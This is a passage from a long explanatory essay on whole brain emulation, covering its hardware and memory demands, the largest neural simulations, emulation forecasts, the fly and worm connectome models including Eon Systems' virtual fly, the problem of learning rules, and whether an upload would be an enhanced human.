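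Nearly all of this reading is unnecessary. If a neuron fires once a second, nothing new happens at its outgoing synapses in 9,999 steps out of 10,000. An event-driven program updates a synapse only when a spike arrives, calculating in one go how its state has changed since the last update. This takes about 100 operations per spike, which cuts the synapses' share from 1.4 × 10^19 FLOP/s to about 1.7 × 10^16. The neurons still need 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s, so the total falls by a factor of about 40, and by less once the chips have to send spikes to one another.

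Storage then becomes the limit, because every synapse must stay in fast memory whether it is active or not. The variables needed for long-term learning double the storage per synapse from 16 bytes to 32, or about 5 petabytes for the whole brain (a petabyte is 1,000 terabytes). Storing some numbers less precisely reduces this to about 3.5 petabytes. An H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so holding even the reduced version takes roughly 40,000 chips.

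Reducing the number of chips to 20,000 or 10,000 would mean deleting the weakest half to nine-tenths of the synapses. Nobody has tested what this does to a detailed brain model, and it seems risky for an upload. At about $30,000 each, 10,000 to 40,000 chips would cost between $300 million and $1.2 billion. Newer chips have more memory, so fewer would be needed.

Even 40,000 chips may be too few. If each neuron fires once a second, the event-driven program still moves about 10^16 bytes a second, in scattered reads that reach perhaps 10 to 30% of a chip's peak memory bandwidth. It would therefore need 12,000 to 36,000 chips. Three spikes a second is also within the normal range for human neurons, and would triple that number.

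Adding chips doesn't increase the speed much either, because all of them must finish one step before any can start the next. With 20,000 chips, each handles 4.3 million neurons and needs about 11 microseconds to do the arithmetic for one step, which covers 100 microseconds of brain time. The emulation could therefore run perhaps five times faster than a living brain, but not ten times.

Engineers call this imbalance the memory wall, and it has grown for decades. Zanichelli and colleagues report that every two years, the peak arithmetic speed of hardware has roughly tripled, while memory bandwidth has grown 1.6-fold and bandwidth between chips 1.4-fold. The Earth Simulator, a Japanese supercomputer, had 10 terabytes of memory in 2004. El Capitan, an American machine of the 2020s, has 540 times as much memory and 42,400 times the speed.

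### The largest simulations so far

In 2024 a team at Fudan University in China simulated 86 billion simple neurons on about 14,000 GPUs, the class of chip that includes the H100. Asimov Press reports that the model ran at 1/120 of real time, so simulating about five minutes of brain activity took some ten hours. It was slow mainly because GPUs had to wait for messages from their neighbours. The team extrapolated the wiring from a coarse MRI scan and gave the neurons an average of 600 synapses each, a tenth to a fifth as many as a real neuron has.

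*CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger simulation, with 86 billion point neurons and 100 trillion synapses, run on 18,432 nodes of LineShine, a supercomputer in Shenzhen. The simulation sustained 2.4 × 10^16 FLOP/s, about 1% of those nodes' peak. Delivering spikes requires fetching scattered synapses from memory, with very little arithmetic for each one. Messages between processors average 357 bytes, but network links need messages of several thousand bytes to work efficiently.

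CerebroSim saves memory by regenerating a neuron's synapses from the same random seed each time the neuron fires, instead of storing them. It can do this because its wiring is random, within limits that come from MRI data. In a test, this and a more compact index cut memory use to 22% of the usual amount. An emulation would have to keep the scanned brain's synapses in memory, because no seed would reproduce them. CerebroSim's synapses also never change. Feng and colleagues left out plasticity because biologists do not yet know enough to set its parameters across a whole brain.

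These models contain as many neurons as a human brain, but they simulate very little of each neuron's biology. The most detailed large run that Feng and colleagues describe simulates a mouse cortex with 9 million biophysical neurons and 26 billion synapses on 145,728 nodes of the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku. At the same number of neurons per node, a human brain would need nearly 10,000 machines of that size.

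Small brain models can run much faster than real time. *Fast and Flexible Spiking Network Simulations on Massively Distributed On-Chip Memory Accelerators* (Schöfmann, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2026) reports running a standard model of a square millimetre of cortex, with 77,000 neurons and 300 million synapses, at 22.7 times real-time speed. The simulation used four Graphcore processors, which place memory beside each computing core. With eight processors, the speed fell to at most 15.6 times real time because the extra communication took more time than the extra cores saved.

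Speed of this kind matters for studying learning, which unfolds over hours or days, but simulating a whole brain this way would take a great deal of hardware and power. At four processors per 300 million synapses, a human brain's 170 trillion synapses would need more than two million processors. Schöfmann and colleagues measured about 13 billionths of a joule for each spike that reaches a synapse. If each synapse received one spike a second, the simulation would draw about 2.2 megawatts, roughly 100,000 times the power of a living brain.

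Better software may reduce some of these computing requirements. According to *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs* (2025), no GPU program for networks of point neurons had scaled to entire computing clusters while meeting neuroscientists' standards of accuracy. Brain modellers have only recently started learning to spread one model across thousands of chips, which AI companies have worked on for a decade.

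### Does scanning really trail electronics?

Computers have come much closer than microscopes to what a human emulation needs. Some simulations already have as many neurons as a human brain, while the largest finished wiring map is of a fruit fly's brain. A human brain has 30 million times the volume of a fly's, according to *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025). The chips for one moderately detailed emulation would cost about $1 billion, while the electron microscopes for one human scan would cost at least $19 billion.

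It is less clear that electronics have improved faster in the ways that matter here. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the data rate of recordings from living brains has grown about 100-fold since 2008, counting both the number of neurons and how often each is sampled. The table compares this with the growth in hardware that their two-year rates imply over the same 17 years.

| Measure | Approximate growth, 2008 to 2025 |
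|---|---|
| Peak arithmetic speed | 11,000-fold |
| Neural recording | 100-fold |
| Memory bandwidth | 54-fold |
| Bandwidth between chips | 17-fold |

Computers' arithmetic speed has grown much faster than the capacity to record brain activity, but memory bandwidth and communication between chips, which now limit brain models, have not. The comparison is much the same with a slower estimate of growth in recording. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* estimates that the number of neurons researchers can record at once grows about 100-fold in 25 years. Over the same period, the same hardware growth rates give increases of about 360-fold in memory bandwidth and 67-fold in the bandwidth of links between chips.

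Wiring maps have lagged more clearly. The cost of mapping one neuron fell about 165-fold in the nearly 40 years between the first worm connectome and recent work on larval zebrafish. Sandberg and Bostrom found that a dollar bought ten times more computing every 5.6 years, and at that rate computing would have become about ten million times cheaper over the same period. The comparison is rough because fish and worm neurons differ, but no reasonable adjustment would close the gap. Scanning does sometimes advance in jumps, though. PATHFINDER's 84-fold gain in proofreading came in one step, and chipmakers need about eight years to match that gain even in arithmetic.

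The roadmap attributes the difference to funding. Gamers, offices and, more recently, AI companies buy chips in enormous numbers, and their spending funds the next generation of chips whether or not anyone wants to emulate a brain. Microscopy and computational neuroscience depend on research grants and niche uses, so their funding is smaller and less predictable, and they rely on small groups. Some tasks, such as handling huge numbers of tissue blocks, are useful to almost no one outside brain emulation. Sandberg and Bostrom thought that these tasks needed the most support and were the hardest to forecast. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on the goals of brain emulation.

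This explanation holds up well, but a mass market improves chips in the ways its customers want. AI companies want dense arithmetic, and chips have become extremely good at it. The scattered memory access that a brain model needs has improved much more slowly.

In 2008, Sandberg and Bostrom expected large emulations to be limited by computing power and by funding for big scanning facilities. Zanichelli and colleagues instead call the shortage of biological data the more fundamental limit. The best evidence for their view comes from small animals. Asimov Press estimates that a single chip from the 1980s could run about 2,000 simple neurons, several times more than the worm C. elegans has. The worm's wiring has been public since 1986, but there is still no good emulation of it. Neither faster computers nor another wiring map alone would have helped, because the missing information is mostly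 about what the neurons do.

### How the 2008 hardware dates have held up

Sandberg and Bostrom also calculated when $1 million would buy enough computing for each level. They used a fast trend from supercomputers, with a tenfold gain every 3.7 years, and a slow trend from ordinary computers, with a tenfold gain every 6.4 years. For level 4, at the printed 10^18 FLOP/s, the fast trend gave 2019 and the slow one 2042. For level 5, the dates were 2033 and 2068, respectively.

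The fast trend has not held. El Capitan delivers 1.74 × 10^18 FLOP/s, and Zanichelli and colleagues put the typical price of such a supercomputer at $600 million. At that price, $1 million buys about 3 × 10^15 FLOP/s, less than 1/300 of what the fast trend projected for 2019. Going by the H100's peak speed on dense AI arithmetic, $1 million buys about 3 × 10^16 FLOP/s, but that is still only 1/30 of the projection, and most of it is of no use to a brain model.

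The slow trend has predicted computing prices well. It implied that $1 million would buy 10^15 FLOP/s in 2023 and about 2 × 10^15 by 2025, slightly less than El Capitan's buyers got per million dollars. Memory has fallen further behind its forecast. The roadmap forecast that by 2019 $1 million would buy the 8,000 terabytes needed for level 4, yet El Capitan has only 5,400 terabytes and cost hundreds of times as much. This comparison overstates the shortfall, because El Capitan's price includes its processors and its memory is an expensive, very fast type.

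So electronics missed the optimistic dates too. Computing power now looks nearly sufficient partly because the estimate of what an emulated brain needs has fallen from 10^22 FLOP/s to about 10^19 or less. Some of that drop comes from event-driven programming, which does reduce the computation required, and some comes from assuming that each neuron can be modeled with five compartments instead of 10,000. If that assumption is wrong, computing could again become the main obstacle.

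### Forecasts of the first human emulation

In a 2009 lecture, the neuroscientist Henry Markram promised a computer simulation of a human brain within ten years, according to Scientific American's *Another Perspective on Massive Brain Simulations*. No such simulation existed by 2019. Two later forecasts are more explicit about their methods and uncertainty.

Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, generated 100,000 random futures and counted when emulation arrived in each. A future needs enough affordable computing, a working scanner, and enough neuroscience to turn a scan into a model, and emulation arrives when the last of these does. For each future, the program drew:

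- a required level of detail, centred on level 5;
- a computing budget between $1 million and $1 billion;
- a curve for the price of computing, fitted to past data but levelling off eventually;
- a start date for serious scanning research within 30 years, followed by about a decade of work;
- a much more uncertain time for the neuroscience.

Among futures in which emulation arrived, it did so before 2040 in 2.4%, by 2053 in a quarter, before 2064 in half and by 2080 in three-quarters. Hardware was the last requirement to be met in 56% of cases, neuroscience in 35% and scanning in 8%.

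The figure for scanning is low because of Sandberg's assumptions, and it is compatible with scanning being behind. He limited the computing budget but not the scanning budget, and modelled scanning as an engineering project comparable to the Human Genome Project. The hardware share is high partly because he used the roadmap's estimates of the computing power needed, which include 10^22 FLOP/s at level 5. Lower estimates would move many of these futures into the other two groups.

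The results also depend on the price data. Using a different history of computing prices moved the median date only to 2059, but neuroscience was then the last requirement met in 51% of cases and hardware in 32%. The share of futures in which computing never became good enough rose from 20% to 51%. Sandberg fairly described the model as largely a combination of his own guesses. It is more useful for showing how those guesses interact than for predicting dates.

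Max Schons, who led the 2025 report, published a forecast in Asimov Press in 2026, based on technology trends and dozens of conversations with experts. He expects an accurate emulation of a brain with under a million neurons, such as a fruit fly's, in three to eight years. If that succeeds, a convincing mouse emulation could follow in the 2030s for about $1 billion, and an emulation of a generic human brain, not an upload, by the late 2040s for tens of billions. He calls these figures optimistic. Costs could be ten times higher, and the human emulation could come 20 to 50 years later.

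Schons also estimates that a first human connectome would cost about $100 billion at current prices. For a complete emulation to cost tens of billions, scanning must therefore become several times cheaper by the 2040s. That is plausible given recent progress, but scanning has the fewest paying customers of any part of the work. He doubts that AI will shorten the schedule dramatically, because much of the work is handling tissue, which can go only as fast as the chemistry allows.

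Sandberg's median falls within Schons's margin of error, so the two forecasts overlap more than their headline dates suggest. They are not independent, though, because both build on the 2008 roadmap and Sandberg is among the experts Schons thanks.

### If the computers are ready first

If computing power is the last requirement to be met, the first human emulation will be slow or very expensive. The public will have had plenty of warning, because researchers will already have emulated smaller animals and will be waiting for a powerful enough computer. If scanning or neuroscience comes last, computers will have kept improving in the meantime, and many more emulations could quickly follow the first.

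Sandberg measured this by "overshoot", the number of emulations that $1 million could run when the first one arrives. When hardware came last, overshoot was between 0.001 and 1. When scanning or neuroscience came last, it was most often below 1,000, but in some futures it reached billions. In those futures the brain turned out to be unexpectedly simple and the breakthrough came late, and Sandberg was unsure how seriously to take them. If scanning came last, a few scanned brains might be copied a very large number of times. The breakthrough could arrive suddenly if neuroscience came last, after a long period in which the field seemed to make no progress.

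Spare computing power would probably allow more copies of an emulation before it allowed much faster ones, because adding chips does little for speed when they must synchronise at every step. There is no surplus yet. The chips for one emulation cost $300 million to $1.2 billion, so $1 million buys less than half a percent of one. If prices follow the roadmap's slow trend until 2048, about when Schons expects the first human emulation, $1 million would pay for two to nine. The number could be lower, since memory determines how many chips a brain needs and has improved more slowly than arithmetic. On the same trend, each further decade of waiting for a scan would multiply the number of emulations $1 million buys by about 37.

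## From a wiring diagram to a working brain

To turn a connectome into a running model, modellers must add how strongly each synapse acts, how each cell responds to its inputs, and how both change with experience. The most complete attempt so far, a model of the fruit fly brain, predicts a few reflexes well but cannot learn.

### What the wiring doesn't show

The number of synapses between two neurons is only a rough guide to how strongly one drives the other. The strength also depends on how much transmitter each synapse releases and on the receptors that pick it up. Receptors can even reverse the effect, so in fruit flies the transmitter glutamate excites some cells and inhibits others. Nobody can yet predict which it will do at each connection across a whole brain.

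Some signals bypass synapses. Neurons release neuropeptides, small chains of amino acids that drift through the tissue and act on any cell with the right receptor. They also release neuromodulators such as dopamine, which change how whole circuits respond. Troitsky Variant's *Муха на экране* ("The Fly on the Screen", 2026) cites Eve Marder's classic work on a small cluster of lobster neurons, in which modulators make the same network behave quite differently. A connectome would look much the same whichever chemicals were present.

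Update rules, which describe how neurons and synapses change from one moment to the next, are harder still to recover, because a scan captures every synapse at a single instant. It may show that a synapse is large, but not what would make it grow or shrink.

Recordings from living animals could supply some of the missing numbers. But according to Zanichelli and colleagues, as of 2025 no method had captured single spikes from more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once, and very few datasets combine wiring and activity from the same individual. Many different sets of synaptic strengths can produce the same activity, so recording alone may not identify the right set. Researchers can narrow the possibilities by switching chosen neurons on or off and measuring how activity changes elsewhere.

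### One equation for every neuron

Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, filled these gaps with deliberately simple assumptions. They modelled 127,400 neurons from the female fly connectome as identical point neurons. Each one has a voltage v and an input g, which follow two equations:

dv/dt = (g − (v − V_rest)) / T

dg/dt = −g / τ

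The first equation moves the voltage towards the sum of its resting value, V_rest, and any incoming input. The second makes the input fade. The resting voltage is −52 millivolts, T is 20 milliseconds and τ is 5 milliseconds. If the voltage reaches −45 millivolts, the neuron fires, returns to −52, and cannot fire again for 2.2 milliseconds.

When neuron j fires, the input to each neuron i that it connects to jumps 1.8 milliseconds later by an amount w:

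w = ± (number of synapses from j to i) × 0.275 millivolts

The synapse count comes from the connectome. The sign depends on each neuron's transmitter, which software predicts from the neuron's appearance in the images. The team treated neurons that release GABA or glutamate as inhibitory (minus) and all others as excitatory (plus).

A spike through one synapse raises the neuron's voltage by only about 0.04 millivolts, because the input fades faster than the voltage can respond. So a resting neuron needs simultaneous input through roughly 160 synapses to fire, whether from one partner neuron or many.

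The team tuned only the 0.275 and took every other constant from earlier fly research. They chose the value so that sugar-sensing neurons firing 100 times a second would drive the motor neuron MN9 to about 80% of its maximum rate, so the model's basic response to sugar was partly built in. Raising or lowering the value by 30% changed few of the model's other predictions.

### From sugar to proboscis

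A hungry fly that tastes sugar extends its proboscis, the tube it eats with. To reproduce this, Shiu and colleagues made the sugar-sensing neurons on one side of the simulated mouthparts fire at random times around a set average rate. These neurons excite a second layer, and the activity spreads through further cells to a group that connects directly to the motor neurons. Silencing a cell type called Roundup weakens the simulated response more than silencing any other cell in this group. The last step is MN9, a motor neuron that lifts the largest segment of the proboscis.

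When the sugar neurons fired 10 times a second, 45 neurons in the whole brain responded, and at 200 times a second, 455 did. Sugar on the left activated the right MN9 more strongly than the left one, which fits the way a real fly bends its proboscis towards food. The team then shuffled the connection strengths at random. Sugar activated MN9 in every run with the real wiring but in only one of 100 shuffled versions. The response therefore depends on the measured connection strengths, not just on having a large network of the right kind.

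### How often the predictions held

Shiu and colleagues could check 164 of the model's predictions against experiments on flies, and 91% were correct. Most of these checks came from a single screen, in which the team used light to switch on 106 types of neuron in living flies, one type at a time, and watched whether the proboscis moved. The model had predicted movement for 11 types, and 10 of them produced it. It had predicted no movement for the other 95, but four of them produced some.

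The model got 101 of 106 predictions right, or 95%, but a rule that always predicted "no movement" would have scored 87%. The model's 84% success rate on the other 58 predictions is a better measure of what it can do.

Some of those predictions were not obvious. Researchers had thought that taste neurons called Ir94e attracted flies to low concentrations of salt. The model predicted that these neurons would suppress the proboscis response to weak sugar but not to strong sugar, and experiments confirmed both predictions. In a separate circuit, which makes a fly groom its antennae, two groups of touch neurons connect to the same cell through 103 and 78 synapses. The model predicted that only the first group would activate the cell strongly, and recordings from live flies confirmed this. Counting the direct synapses would not have revealed the difference, because the rest of the network also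 affects the cell.

The model failed to reproduce the effects of two cell types. Activating Phantom, an inhibitory cell type, makes real flies extend the proboscis, probably by silencing another inhibitory cell. In the model, every neuron is silent until something excites it, so inhibiting a cell at rest does nothing. The second cell type, Usnea, is necessary for the response in real flies but made no difference in the model. When the team blocked the gene that Usnea needs to process neuropeptides, the flies behaved as if Usnea had been silenced, which suggests that it relies on neuropeptide signals, which the model lacks.

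### Four decades of trying with the worm

The worm C. elegans has only 302 neurons, and the map of their connections dates from 1986. OpenWorm, an open-source project begun in 2011, set out to simulate the whole animal cell by cell. Its contributors have built a simulated body and several versions of the nervous system, but no model yet produces the worm's normal range of behaviour.

Models of particular behaviours have done better. Shlizerman and Kim (2019), in *Dynamic Worm*, joined a connectome of 279 neurons to equations that turn neural activity into muscle forces and body postures, with forces on the body feeding back to the neurons. They tested the model by injecting current into chosen neurons and by pushing on the body, and it produced crawling movements. BAAIWorm, published by a team in Beijing in 2024, has fewer neurons (136) but divides each into compartments. Its builders tuned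 the connections to match recorded activity. In a simulated three-dimensional environment, it zigzags towards food much as a real worm does. Its synapses do not change, so it cannot learn where the food was.

In 2023 Francesco Randi and colleagues at Princeton tested how well the wiring predicts the flow of signals. They used light to activate neurons in the worm's head one at a time while recording the others, and covered 23,433 pairs. The signals flowed differently from what models based on the anatomy predicted. Some neurons affected each other without a wired connection, and many of these effects disappeared in mutant worms with impaired neuropeptide release. Some of the chemical signals acted in less than a second, so modellers cannot treat them as a slow background influence.

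This helps explain why the worm has been so hard to emulate. Emulation may still be possible, because Randi's team also found that their measured atlas predicted the worm's spontaneous activity better than anatomy did. This suggests that experiments could supply some of the information missing from the wiring diagram.

### Fitting the numbers nobody has measured

If researchers know what a circuit does, they can sometimes infer the numbers missing from its wiring diagram. Janne Lappalainen and colleagues did this in 2024 for the part of the fly's brain that detects motion. Their model has 64 cell types and tens of thousands of neurons. They fixed its wiring to match the connectome and set the 734 remaining numbers by training the network to detect motion in video. The trained network then predicted the activity of real neurons that had not been used in training, and its predictions agreed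 with about 25 independent studies.

So a wiring diagram can narrow the possibilities enough for training to find roughly the right answer. But the method needs a well-defined task to train on, such as detecting motion, and nobody could write one down for most parts of a human brain. As the Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* (2026) points out, the network also doesn't describe any particular fly's visual system, because its builders made a circuit template from many samples of the repeating visual circuit.

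The cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex described earlier is the largest sample with both wiring and activity data from the same animal. Researchers recorded about 75,000 neurons while the mouse watched videos, then preserved the brain and mapped the wiring of the same tissue. They found that neurons with similar responses were more likely to connect, even after accounting for how close together their fibres ran. A neural network trained on recordings from several mice could also predict how the neurons would respond to new videos.

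That network, often called a digital twin of the mouse's visual cortex, is a simulation and not an emulation. Its architecture came from machine learning, and the researchers used the connectome to interpret it rather than to build it. So few axons had been proofread that the connectome was too incomplete to run as a faithful copy.

### Eon Systems' embodied fly

In March 2026 Eon Systems, a San Francisco startup, released a video of a virtual fly that walks towards food, stops to groom off dust, and eats. Its chief executive, Michael Andregg, announced "We've uploaded a fruit fly" in a post reproduced in Phonandroid's *Le cerveau d'une mouche a-t-il vraiment été transféré dans un ordinateur ?* (2026). He also called the fly "a real uploaded animal", according to Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?* (2026).

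Eon Systems' technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), is much more careful. It describes a combination of published models that exchange signals every 15 milliseconds. Contact with food or dust activates the matching sensory neurons in Shiu's brain model. The program reads the activity of a few output neurons, converts it into commands such as "turn" or "groom", and passes these to a simulated body. The body's movement then changes what the fly senses.

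| Part of the virtual fly | Where it came from |
|---|---|
| Connections and synapse counts | Measured in one female fly |
| Behaviour of each neuron | Shiu and colleagues' single equation |
| Body shape and joints | An X-ray scan of a fly |
| Vision | Lappalainen's trained model, which hardly affects what the fly does |
| How strongly brain signals steer the body | Chosen by hand |
| Leg movements | Controllers trained to imitate real flies |
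| Nerve cord, hormones, hunger, learning | Missing or largely missing |

A real fly's brain controls the legs through the nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord. About 1,300 neurons descend from the brain to the cord, according to *Distributed control circuits across a brain-and-cord connectome* (2026). The cord's own circuits coordinate the steps. Eon's model uses only a handful of the descending neurons and has no cord. Eon's engineers compare these neurons to a car's steering wheel and pedals, which let an observer predict the car's path without simulating the engine.

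This makes the video weak evidence about the brain model. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*, an essay published two weeks later, argues that three rules could replace the connectome with little visible difference: groom if dusty, feed if there is sugar, otherwise walk forward. The Carboncopies Foundation, which promotes brain emulation research, adds that a body with built-in walking can turn even badly timed signals into convincing steps. Both are right about the video, but Shiu's experiments independently support the brain model's grooming and feeding circuits.

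In *The digital sphinx* (2026), Bing Brunton's team at the University of Washington made the point with an absurd model. They connected a network based on the worm's connectome to a simulated fly body and trained a second network to translate between the two, and the fly walked. Srinivas Turaga of the Janelia Research Campus, quoted in The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* (2026), thinks any random network connected to the body in Eon's way might make it walk too.

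The sphinx is a reason for caution about this whole type of model, but its design differs from Eon's. Brunton's team trained the link between brain and legs, while Eon's engineers say they set theirs by hand and used controllers that could already produce walking. Peer reviewers also noted that Brunton's team had not tried replacing the worm's wiring with a random or shuffled network, which would show whether the wiring contributed anything. One reviewer suggested that the worm's circuits might have supplied a useful rhythm, since crawling, like walking, is rhythmic. Shiu and colleagues had run a shuffling test on their own brain model, but Eon published none for the embodied version.

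Philip Shiu is now Eon's head of engineering and co-authored the 2025 report by Zanichelli and colleagues. He told The Transmitter that the virtual fly is not a full copy of a fly and that he would rather call it a digital twin or an embodied model. Eon had not published a peer-reviewed paper on the virtual fly by mid-October 2026, according to Troitsky Variant.

Phonandroid reports that Andregg claimed 91% behavioural accuracy, but that figure is the share of Shiu's 164 predictions that were correct. Those predictions all concerned feeding and grooming, and the model had no body. Eon's announcement, which Human Progress reposted as *The First Multi-Behavior Brain Upload*, gives 95%. Troitsky Variant could not find that figure in the 2024 paper, but it matches the proboscis screen, where 101 of 106 results were correct.

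The virtual fly cannot learn because the program never changes w, the strength of a connection. If its food made it ill, it would approach that food in the same way next time. Real flies can learn to avoid a smell after a single bad experience.

Interest in such demonstrations grew again in September 2026, when the final version of the male fly's connectome, which includes the nerve cord, was released. Enthusiasts connected it to Doom, Minecraft and the rhythm game Beat Saber. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, Mineault (2026) looked for the source code and found that most of the demos he could check did not show a full loop from sensation to movement. The simulated fly in the Beat Saber demo had been trained on one song and made little use of its visual input. The new map is still an advance, because a model that included the cord could in principle generate walking from measured circuits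 instead of borrowed controllers.

### How much detail can a model ignore?

Whether omissions like these can be repaired depends on scale separation, the assumption that simpler rules can replace everything below some level of detail. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest that a simulation might use a simple rule for each synapse in place of the chemistry inside it, or a molecule's concentration in place of the positions of its individual copies.

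Hanson argued in 1994 that a good enough model of each small part of the brain should exist, because physical influences are local and brain states survive small disturbances. This is a strong reason to expect that emulation will work at some level of detail, but microscopes may not be able to measure the brain at that level, and computers may not be able to simulate it.

The assumption could fail if two synapses with the same size, receptors and ion channels respond differently an hour later because the proteins inside them are arranged differently. A model can treat such differences as noise if they average out over thousands of synapses, but it has to include the proteins if the differences change what the animal does and no simple summary captures them. The same problem might then recur one level down. Sandberg and Bostrom think models could still reproduce particular phenomena even if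 it recurred at every level.

The animal results don't point that way so far. The worm's neuropeptides act outside the wiring, but a model could track their concentrations (level 6 on the roadmap's ladder), so they make emulation harder but not impossible. The fly model's success at level 4 is not strong evidence for scale separation either, because a reflex ends too quickly for slow chemical changes to affect it much.

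A better test would be to model the same animal at two neighbouring levels of detail and check whether the finer model predicts the results of new experiments more accurately. The data for this do not yet exist. Zanichelli and colleagues recommend collecting wiring, activity and molecular data from the same individual worms, fish and flies, so that modellers can find out which details matter before anyone pays for the same work on a mammal.

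### Why frozen synapses are the main shortfall

Most of the omissions described so far make a model less accurate, but fixing its synapses removes its ability to learn. The fly model, BAAIWorm and the largest human-scale simulation all have fixed synapses, and the model behind the 2025 computing estimates lets them change only briefly.

A human upload with frozen synapses might remember its life before the scan and might hold a conversation for a few minutes, using ongoing neural activity to keep track. It would form no lasting memory of the conversation. People with severe damage to the hippocampus have a similar problem, but they can still learn new physical skills, which a frozen upload could not. The upload would also not meet the roadmap's standard for a generic human emulation, which requires the full human capacity to learn.

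Brains change on several timescales. Synapses strengthen or weaken for fractions of a second after a burst of spikes, and modellers describe this fairly well. Longer-lasting changes in strength develop over minutes to hours, and neurons grow and remove synapses over days to weeks. Researchers know much less about the rules governing these slower processes, which involve gene activity and making new proteins.

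Better microscopes alone would not reveal a synapse's learning rule. An experimenter has to see the synapse before and after the animal learns something, but the methods that show every synapse destroy the tissue, so they provide only one look. Researchers can measure neurons in a dish repeatedly, though the artificial stimulation they use may not resemble what happens in a living brain.

A wrong learning rule could be worse than none, because it would keep altering synapses and the mistakes can accumulate, whereas an error in a fixed synapse stays the same size. Drugs give some idea of how sensitive the rules are. Benzodiazepines can stop people forming new memories while they are still able to talk, and common antidepressants change how people process emotion. An upload with slightly wrong rules might resemble the person closely at first and become less like them every month.

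The rules of plasticity probably differ much less between people than the wiring does, since they depend mostly on genes and cell types. Working them out would be a very hard research problem, but researchers might be able to do it once and reuse the rules for each scan, with adjustments for the person's genes.

### Can anyone copy a brain without understanding it?

Hanson's comparison with porting software implies that engineers can treat learning rules like any other property of the parts. They would measure how each kind of synapse changes and put that rule into the model, without needing to know what the synapse is for. Sandberg and Bostrom argue that if the brain uses rhythmic firing to link the elements of a thought, a model with accurate neurons and synapses will produce the rhythm whether or not its builders know about it.

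Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, thinks this plan would fail in practice and gives eight examples. He would like to be wrong, because he thinks an upload that nobody knew how to modify would be safer than one that people could take apart and improve.

His most persuasive example comes from breastfeeding. While a baby suckles, oxytocin neurons in the mother's brain fire together every few minutes, and each burst releases milk. This pattern is easy to describe, but researchers took decades to reproduce it from models of the individual neurons. The model that succeeded in 2008 needed dendrites that release chemicals as well as receive signals, and oxytocin that spreads through the tissue instead of crossing a synapse. The researchers had easy access to the cells and knew exactly what result they wanted, whereas someone copying a whole brain without understanding it would not know that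 the bursts were missing.

The failure to emulate C. elegans is another of his examples, along with the history of attempts to simulate two other small circuits.

Four more concern slow or hidden changes inside cells. An animal that feels sick a few hours after trying a new food learns to avoid it, and the taste sets off two chemical changes in its cortex, one lasting about three hours and the other about eight. A scientist who tested those neurons for a few seconds at a time would get results that made no sense. Neurons can also store information by changing which genes are active. Glia, the brain's support cells, can do the same over several hours. Many receptors start chemical chain reactions that can alter almost anything about a cell, including how it learns.

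The remaining example is a strange type of synapse in the thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain. It joins three neurons instead of two, and one of them sends its output through a dendrite. Byrnes suspects that brains contain many such oddities. If there are as many oddities as there are circuits with a distinct purpose, studying every oddity saves no work over understanding the circuits. He estimates that there are at most a few thousand such circuits, because about 20,000 genes have to specify them as well as the rest of the body. Even a fly's brain has thousands of cell types.

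The fly model is the best evidence for Hanson's view. Shiu and colleagues used the same equation for every cell, and the model identified the main neurons of the grooming circuit from the circuit's inputs and outputs alone. It also corrected a mistaken belief about what the Ir94e neurons do, which a model built from existing understanding would probably have repeated. But the team chose feeding and grooming because earlier work had identified the sensory neurons involved and the behaviour they produce. The team could not have calculated a success rate for a part of the brain whose correct output nobody knows.

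The fly vision model is evidence for Byrnes's view. Its builders had no measurements for 734 of its parameters, but they could find values for them because they knew that the circuit detects motion.

The evidence from the worm partly supports each side. Its wiring was not enough, as Byrnes's argument would suggest, and modellers did not know which other facts they needed. Yet Randi's team improved the predictions by activating neurons and recording the effects, without a theory of what each neuron is for. Similarly, in the Usnea experiment, Shiu's team noticed that silencing the cell had a large effect in flies but none in the model, which led them to the missing neuropeptides.

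These cases suggest that experiments which switch parts on and off can replace much of the understanding that Byrnes asks for, because they show when something is missing from a model and roughly where to look. His objection remains strong for slow learning, where the effect of a missing part may not show up for hours or weeks. It is also stronger for people than for flies, because nobody can switch neurons on and off one by one throughout a living human brain. The builders of a human emulation would have to rely on results from animals, patients and tissue samples, and they would need enough theory to judge when those results apply.

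## Why an uploaded person would be an enhanced human

Suppose researchers could fill these gaps and run a complete emulation of one person's brain. One view is that the result would be the same person with new abilities, and not an artificial intelligence in the usual sense. The case for it has six steps:

1. A complete emulation keeps the memories, skills, attachments and motives of the person it copies.
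2. Those traits decide whose mind it is, whatever material carries them.
3. The upload is therefore that person.
4. Running on a computer gives the person new powers, such as speed and backup copies.
5. The upload's goals come from the person's earlier life, so nobody has designed a mind with goals of its own.
6. The upload is therefore an enhanced human and not an independent artificial mind.

This version combines claims that different authors made separately. Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) describes successful uploading as preserving a mind's memories, skills, values and consciousness, and says an uploaded mind would be much easier to enhance. Sandberg and Bostrom mention that emulation may be a "radical new form of human enhancement", but don't argue for it. Kenneth Hayworth defends the second step in *Killed by bad philosophy* (2010). He identifies the self with the memories,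 skills and inclinations built up over a lifetime, so in his view an uploaded copy of you would be you. Eric Mandelbaum, a sceptic, makes the point about goals in *Everything and More* (2022), where he says part of the appeal of uploads is that nobody would have to design goals for them.

Schneider and Mandik take the opposite view in *How Philosophy of Mind can Shape the Future*. They think uploading at best creates a computational copy of the person, and they class that copy as artificial intelligence.

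Part of this disagreement is about what "human" means. The philosopher Eric Olson, in *The Central Dogma Of Transhumanism*, allows that a person in a computer might be psychologically human without being biologically human. Such an upload could still be a different person from the original. The argument could therefore support the weaker conclusion that the upload has a human mind with one person's character, or the stronger conclusion that it is the same person, conscious and alive.

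### What kind of emulation the argument needs

The 2008 roadmap's success criteria show how much an emulation must achieve to support each conclusion.

| Criterion | What the emulation must do | What that would support |
|---|---|---|
| 4, generic | Show the full range of human behaviour and learning | A human-like mind that is nobody in particular |
| 5, individual | Behave like one particular brain and keep most of its memories and skills | A mind with one person's character |
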